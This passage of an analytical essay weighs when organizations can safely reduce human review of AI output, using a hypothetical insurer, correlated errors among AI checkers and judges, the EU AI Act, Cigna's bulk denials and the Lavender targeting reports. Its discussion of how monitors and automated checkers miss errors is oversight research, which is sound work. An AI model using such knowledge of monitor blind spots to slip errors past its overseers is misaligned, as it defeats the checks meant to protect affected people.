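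The premise that the clerk spoils more drafts than she corrects is the weakest, because most of these experiments tested people who took advice, not people who looked for rare mistakes in finished work. Clerks who notice 60% of the 50 wrong drafts correct 30 a month, so they would do net harm only if they spoiled more than 30 of the 9,950 correct ones, or about three in 1,000. That limit falls as the AI becomes more accurate. If the AI made 500 mistakes a month and the clerks still noticed 60% of them, the limit would be about 32 in 1,000.

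However, clerks who approve nearly every draft unchanged can't spoil many. If the insurer's records show that clerks changed 40 drafts last month, they spoiled at most 40, and an experienced colleague could re-read those in under three hours.

Suppose the colleague finds that clerks wrongly change 1% of correct drafts, so that each month they spoil about 100 drafts while correcting 30 mistakes. The insurer could redesign the review before abandoning it. A clerk who disagrees with a draft could send it to a second clerk, who decides whether to change it. If the second clerk upholds 90% of the justified objections and 20% of the unjustified ones, the insurer corrects 27 mistakes and spoils 20 correct drafts a month, with under nine hours of extra reading.

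This argument mostly supports changing review so that the AI decides some cases and people decide others. It supports less review only where the AI is measurably better and the person knows nothing that the AI doesn't.

### Review shifts blame to a powerless person

Overruling a machine can have serious consequences. In 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators shut off pumps that the safety system had started automatically, and part of the reactor core melted. A prominent local journalist later said the plant would have recovered on its own if the operators hadn't intervened.

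*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) puts more weight on what the operators could know. A relief valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct display of the water level the operators needed, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and concluded that there was too much water. A clogged pipe in the same system had caused trouble for weeks, but managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Early news coverage still mostly blamed operator error.

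Elish calls the operators' position a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person in this position protects an automated system by absorbing the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it. Her other examples include the operator of the Uber test car in Tempe, who at the time faced possible criminal charges.

Combined with Green's criticism of oversight policies, this gives the following argument:

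- An organization makes a reviewer responsible for an AI system's errors.
- It doesn't give her the time, information or authority to prevent them.
- Other people see that a human is in charge and stop asking who chose the system and whether it works.
- Review therefore protects the organization, at the expense of the reviewer and the people the system harms.

Green concludes that oversight policies give a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms do. Hindi (2025), writing in *Green*, quotes him as saying that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

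The insurer's clerks would be in this position even if they worked well. Each of the four reads 2,500 drafts a month. If she notices 60% of the errors, she still approves five wrong decisions a month, or 60 a year. Whether one of them leads to a disaster is mostly luck, and disciplining her for that one would not change the other 59.

The argument's weakest premise is that the blame would go to the right place without the reviewer. An insurer that sends out refusals nobody has read may avoid responsibility just as easily. A claimant who loses her treatment still needs someone who can open her file, explain the decision and reverit it, but that person doesn't need to have approved the other 9,999 drafts. The manager who decides how many drafts to check can answer for the error rate.

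Green doesn't propose simply abandoning oversight either. He would require a government agency to justify using the algorithm and to produce evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan through a democratic process. This puts the burden on the people who choose the system. But it could delay an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it would replace, so the agency should have to report the officials' error rate too.

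The blame argument therefore supports requiring fewer approvals and giving more power to the people who approve. It doesn't support checking less, because the insurer could make the manager responsible and still have clerks read every refusal.

### An automated checker does it better

Many companies already use one AI system to check another. The argument for letting it replace the reviewer is:

- An automated checker catches more errors than a person does, as Anthropic's classifier did when it blocked 89% of the planted commands.
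- It doesn't get tired, and it costs little.
- The reviewers can spend the hours they save on harder cases.
- The insurer should therefore let the checker replace its clerks on ordinary drafts.

Radpour makes a more modest case for adding an AI checker and keeping the person. If a person notices 80% of hazards and an AI notices 70%, and their misses are independent, only 6% of hazards (0.2 × 0.3) get past both. If the person is tired and notices 50%, 15% get past both. But Radpour warns that the most dangerous situation is when the errors become correlated, for example because people defer to the AI.

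In Ghanem's formula, the fraction of errors that both checks miss depends on the fractions m₁ and m₂ that each misses and on the correlation ρ between their misses:

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂))

With a correlation of 0.5, the 6% in Radpour's example becomes 15%, not much better than the 20% that the person would miss alone.

The insurer also has the problem that the checker may resemble the AI that wrote the drafts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs. Models grading other models accepted wrong answers that they would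 also have given, and so overrated weaker models, especially those from their own company.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same with newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each had to choose the better of two answers, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. For n judges with average error correlation ρ, Hossain and colleagues calculate an effective number of judges:

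n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

By this measure, the three models provide about as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges.

With a correlation of 0.56, if each model is wrong 8% of the time, then when one is wrong, another is also wrong about 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 = 60% of the time. A checker that is right on 92% of all questions would therefore catch only about 40% of the first model's mistakes. Some of this overlap may come from errors in the reference answers, because good judges will all appear wrong wherever the reference answer is wrong. When Hossain and colleagues deliberately flipped up to 10% of the reference answers for ten weaker judges, the correlation barely changed. But strong judges make few real errors, so faulty reference answers could account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

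Using a different kind of AI as the checker doesn't reliably prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two specialized decision models from different vendors, all grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap (a correlation of 0.07) between the strongest models and smaller, freely available ones. But the smaller models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so as checkers they would also dispute many correct drafts.

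*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of three models that forecast the answers to 568 questions. These correlations are weaker evidence of a shared flaw, because any sensible forecasters will be wrong together when something surprising happens.

The table shows what these numbers could mean for the insurer, where 20 of the 50 mistakes currently get past the clerks.

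| Share of the AI's mistakes that the checker catches | Missed by checker alone | Missed by checker and clerks, independent | Missed by checker and clerks, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| 40% | 30 | 12 | 18 |

Replacing the clerks with a checker that catches 80% of the AI's mistakes could halve the number of wrong decisions, from 20 to 10. Replacing them with one that catches 40% would raise it to 30, though adding that checker would still help if the clerks kept reading as carefully as before. So the premise that the checker catches more errors than people do is true only if it catches more than 60% of the mistakes this particular AI makes.

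Testing the checker on errors planted by clerks could be misleading, because clerks may invent mistakes that any AI would easily catch. A better test would use claims that experienced clerks have decided without seeing the AI's draft, and count how often the checker objects when the draft is wrong. None of these studies tested AI reviewers on AI-written code, which is the case that matters most to software companies.

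Naito objects to AI checkers in general because someone must check any checker that can be wrong. But clerks can be wrong too, and the insurer can check either by sampling. Naito's point about growth is harder to answer. If the work of reviewing grows by 30% a year and the number of reviewers stays the same, permanently removing 95% of the work gives the insurer only 11.4 more years before it exceeds the reviewers' capacity. Doubling the staff gives it 2.6 more years. Naito hasn't calibrated the model to any real institution, and the insurer's claims may not grow nearly that fast.

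Whether reviewers spend the time they save on harder cases also depends on their manager, who could cut staff instead. The current evidence supports adding an automated checker, which is a different kind of review. It supports reducing human review only where someone has measured how many of the AI's own mistakes the checker catches.

### What the law requires

The law can forbid an organization from reducing human review even when its calculations favor doing so. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, which includes being able to detect anomalies and override its output. This applies even if the system makes fewer mistakes than they do. The Act doesn't require a person to read every output, and it calls for oversight suited to the risk and the system's autonomy. An organization could therefore argue for reviewing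 only a sample of outputs in some cases, but not for having nobody able to intervene.

According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses that the AI Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The list includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, so it isn't clear that it covers software that drafts decisions on claims.

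The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, already applies to such software. Article 22 generally gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made without human involvement. It allows exceptions, such as explicit consent, but even then people can usually ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. An insurer in the EU that sent out refusals no one had read would need to fit one of these exceptions and have staff who could reconsider a claim.

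Romeo and Conti cite legal scholars who think neither law deals adequately with automation bias. The AI Act does say overseers should be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system. But awareness is probably a weak safeguard, given Parasuraman and Manzey's findings about training. Measuring overseers' catch rate would give a company better evidence that they can detect anomalies.

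## Telling a justified reduction from an unnoticed loss of margin

Suppose two insurers use the same AI system. For each insurer, it drafts 10,000 decisions a month and gets 50 of them wrong. Clerks at each insurer read 1,000 of the drafts and notice 60% of the mistakes in them, so they find three. The other 47 wrong decisions go out. Based on this month's figures, a claimant would have no reason to prefer one insurer over the other.

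The first insurer chose to read 10% of drafts. Before cutting back, it had clerks read every draft for several months and planted errors to measure how many they caught. It also wrote a rule that clerks return to reading everything if they find eight or more mistakes in a month, a threshold that chance alone would reach about once in seven years. The second insurer's clerks read fewer drafts without anyone having decided they should, because two clerks left and the others fell behind. They now read about as many drafts as they have time for, though their manager believes they still read nearly all of them.

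Then the supplier updates the model, and the error rate rises from 0.5% to 5%. The next month, clerks at both insurers find about 30 mistakes. The first insurer goes back to full reading, which cuts escaped errors from 470 a month to 200. At the second, clerks used to find about 30 a month when they actually read everything, so the manager might notice the jump from three but could easily take it for a return to normal after a good spell.

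When the AI changes, the two insurers will notice different things and respond differently. The second could close most of the gap without returning to full reading if it counted the drafts its clerks read, planted errors and adopted a rule like the first insurer's.

### Five tests for a cut in review

The first insurer could react because of what it had done beforehand. Its preparations suggest five tests.

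- Somebody decided the cut. Because the first insurer knows that its clerks read 1,000 drafts, it knows that 30 mistakes is a bad month.
- Somebody measured the catch rate. If clerks noticed only 10% of mistakes, they would find about five after the update, too few to trigger the rule.
- The record is long enough for the worst error as well as the common one. If one draft in 5,000 wrongly refuses urgent treatment, clerks reading 10% would catch one about every eight months, while about 16 others went out. The insurer should keep reading every refusal of urgent treatment.
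- A stated event restores checking, and the people and skill to do it remain. Full reading takes about 600 more hours a month than reading 10%, and somebody has to be able to work them.
- Those who gain from the cut are not the only ones judging it, and those who bear the errors have a say. The manager saves $90,000 a month in review costs, while claimants bear much of the harm from wrong refusals. A patients' group could challenge her estimate of that harm, and an auditor who doesn't report to her could plant the errors.

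An insurer that passes may still have cut too far, but it has a good chance of finding out.

### Cigna's bulk denials

PxDx, Cigna's process for refusing small claims, is a hard case because the company can defend parts of it. Cigna automatically pays claims if the procedure fits the patient's diagnosis, and sends only the mismatches to the doctors who sign refusals. ProPublica reported that the doctors spent 1.2 seconds per case, or about 100 hours on 300,000 refusals. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would take 40 hours at that rate, but about four years' work at the four minutes per case Cigna set for prior authorizations.

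One refused claim was for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. The patient appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Cigna paid after an outside reviewer found the test medically necessary.

In its reply, Cigna says that the process covers about 50 low-cost procedures, pays 94% of the claims automatically, and refuses less than 1% of all Cigna claims. Doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and those in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a refused one. Cigna says the savings go to its clients, such as employers. It also says its medical directors review claims whose codes don't match, but the former executive who led the design told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews them.

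Cigna clearly chose this process, and even the worst error does limited harm because the patient has already had the test, which typically costs a few hundred dollars. A surprise bill might still put someone off the next test. But neither ProPublica's report nor Cigna's reply gives the share of refusals that were wrong. The 94% figure describes claims that Cigna paid. Doctors could have estimated the error rate by opening 400 refused files at random, which would have taken about 27 hours at four minutes each.

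Appeals are a poor way to find out how many refusals were wrong. ProPublica reported that in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans within the US public insurance programme for older people), patients appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorization, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. Bulk refusals go through a different process, but if patients won appeals against them as often, and 5% appealed as Cigna expected, 300,000 refusals would lead to 12,000 reversals. Nobody would know how many of the 285,000 refusals without an appeal were also wrong.

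Cigna has not published any rule for returning to fuller review, and patients had no say in the process. They may not know whether it handled their claim. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted Cigna's evidence that it had not used the process to refuse the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. A fourth had received a letter about the process but said he learned what it was from ProPublica.

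The judge let claims of unfair competition and breach of duty go ahead because Cigna's own rules require a doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The court has not decided whether the process was lawful. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) cites a trial date of November 30, 2027.

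### Lavender

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) and The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) reported that the Israeli military used an AI system called Lavender to choose people in Gaza as targets. It rated people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Both reports rely on the same six intelligence officers, whom the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed, so neither independently confirms the other.

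According to the officers, intelligence staff hand-checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets about two weeks into the war. They found Lavender about 90% accurate, and the army authorized its sweeping use. Officers then no longer had to examine the underlying intelligence before approving a strike on a suspected low-ranking militant. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that it was a man. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people. Two officers said the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one low-ranking militant.

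The Israeli military denies using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack." It says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that it assesses the expected civilian harm of each strike. But Human Rights Watch (2024) describes Lavender as a tool that rates people's suspected links to armed groups to label them as military targets. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, cautions that outsiders can't fully verify the reports without access to the military's systems.

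A Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, supports part of the officers' account. Two people said that the military had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction and reduced the requirement to one at the start of the war. A soldier said some poorly trained troops attacked without any human intelligence. Another person thought halving the work was acceptable in war, but said "they sometimes cut all the work."

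If the IDF's account is right, analysts kept examining every target, so there was no reduction in review to judge. If the officers are right, the army chose to reduce review, and did so on better evidence than many organizations collect. With 90% correct in a random sample of 300, the true accuracy would likely be between about 86% and 93%.

But the sample measured Lavender's accuracy, not how well the remaining check caught its errors. Confirming that a target is male can't reveal that the system has marked the wrong man. One officer said most mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

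A longer record would not have helped either, because the sample had already shown that the worst error was common. At 90% accuracy, 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked would not have been militants. The real number may have been higher, because officers said they attacked people with lower ratings on days when they ran short of targets. If the sample covered a list of 20,000 people and a lower threshold then added 17,000, of whom 60% were militants, the number wrongly marked would rise from 2,000 to 8,800, and the sample would not show the increase.

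The reports mention no level of error that would have brought the checks back. The officers attributed the end of mass strikes on low-ranking suspects partly to American pressure and a wish to save bombs. The Post also reported that the intelligence unit had cut Arabic specialists, although an internal audit had found that some of its language software misunderstood slang. Reports to senior commanders didn't show whether a finding came from software or a person, so commanders couldn't easily ask for a closer look at the software's findings.

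The people under attack can't take part in an army's decisions, so military lawyers have to represent their interests. In earlier wars a legal adviser approved each human target, according to sources who spoke to The Guardian, and the army greatly sped up approvals after October 7.

The officers also gave reasons for relying on Lavender. One trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. The system may be more reliable, but nobody has reported a comparison of their error rates. Another said that in war there is no time to investigate every low-ranking suspect. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre and that vetting a target took between three minutes and five hours. For 37,000 targets, that is between about six hours and more than 600 hours per soldier, so the strength of this argument depends on how long an adequate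 check takes. Even if time was too short, that justifies an unchecked strike only if not striking would be worse, which is harder to argue for a low-ranking suspect.

### Code, coding agents, cars and mammograms

The table applies the tests to four earlier cases.

| Cut | Decided? | Catch rate measured? | Record covers the worst error? | Way back? | Who judged it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less human code review at the company with the doubling target | Partly | No | No, reverts miss undiscovered bugs | None reported | Outside researchers, afterwards |
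| Auto mode instead of approval prompts in Claude Code | Yes | Yes | No | Prompts return after repeated blocks | Mainly Anthropic |
| One operator instead of two in Uber's test cars | Yes | No | No | Only after the death in Tempe | Uber |
| One reader for most mammograms in MASAI | Yes | Yes, through interval cancers | Yes, for the software tested | Only while enough radiologists remain | Researchers, against a margin set in advance |

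Three of these cuts were deliberate, as at Cigna, so a documented decision is weak evidence that a cut is safe. The software company most resembles the second insurer, because much of its review decreased without anyone choosing the new level.

Every case in the table has only a weak means of restoring closer review once it has been reduced. Claude Code, for example, relies on a user who may have stopped reading prompts. The Swedish trial does best overall.

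### Whether the tests forbid sensible savings

An organization might never reduce review if it had to pass all five tests first. Few employers could run anything like the Swedish trial, but planting 100 errors takes much less work. If each error takes ten minutes to write and four to review, the first insurer spends about 23 hours on them, compared with the 600 hours a month it saves. The requirements that are hardest to meet are a long enough record and spare staff, and an organization can often avoid both by continuing to review the few kinds of output that could do serious harm.

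When no mistake can do much harm, a rough calculation is enough to justify cutting review. If each review costs $10, checking approvals of $200 dental check-ups saves money only when more than 5% of the approvals are wrong, even if clerks catch every mistake. The manager can therefore stop the reviews without measuring the catch rate or waiting for a long record. The insurer itself bears the cost of the mistakes. Because dentists might learn that nobody checks, she can watch total spending on check-ups and resume reviews if it jumps.

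Cigna similarly once paid every claim for a nerve test without looking at the file. Its own estimate of the savings from refusing some of them works out to about $135 per claim, less than a refusal could cost to process in the usual way. Paying those claims unread easily passes the tests, but if Cigna refuses them unread, the patient may have to pay for the mistakes, even though the sums are just as small.

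If an organization applies the tests only to cuts in review, it may keep a full review that would fail them too, since few employers ever measured what their reviewers caught. A screening programme that insists on its own trial before using AI may go on missing cancers that radiologists with AI would find. If its scanners and software resemble those in the Swedish trial, it could reasonably start now, count its interval cancers from the first month and keep enough radiologists to return to its earlier level of review.
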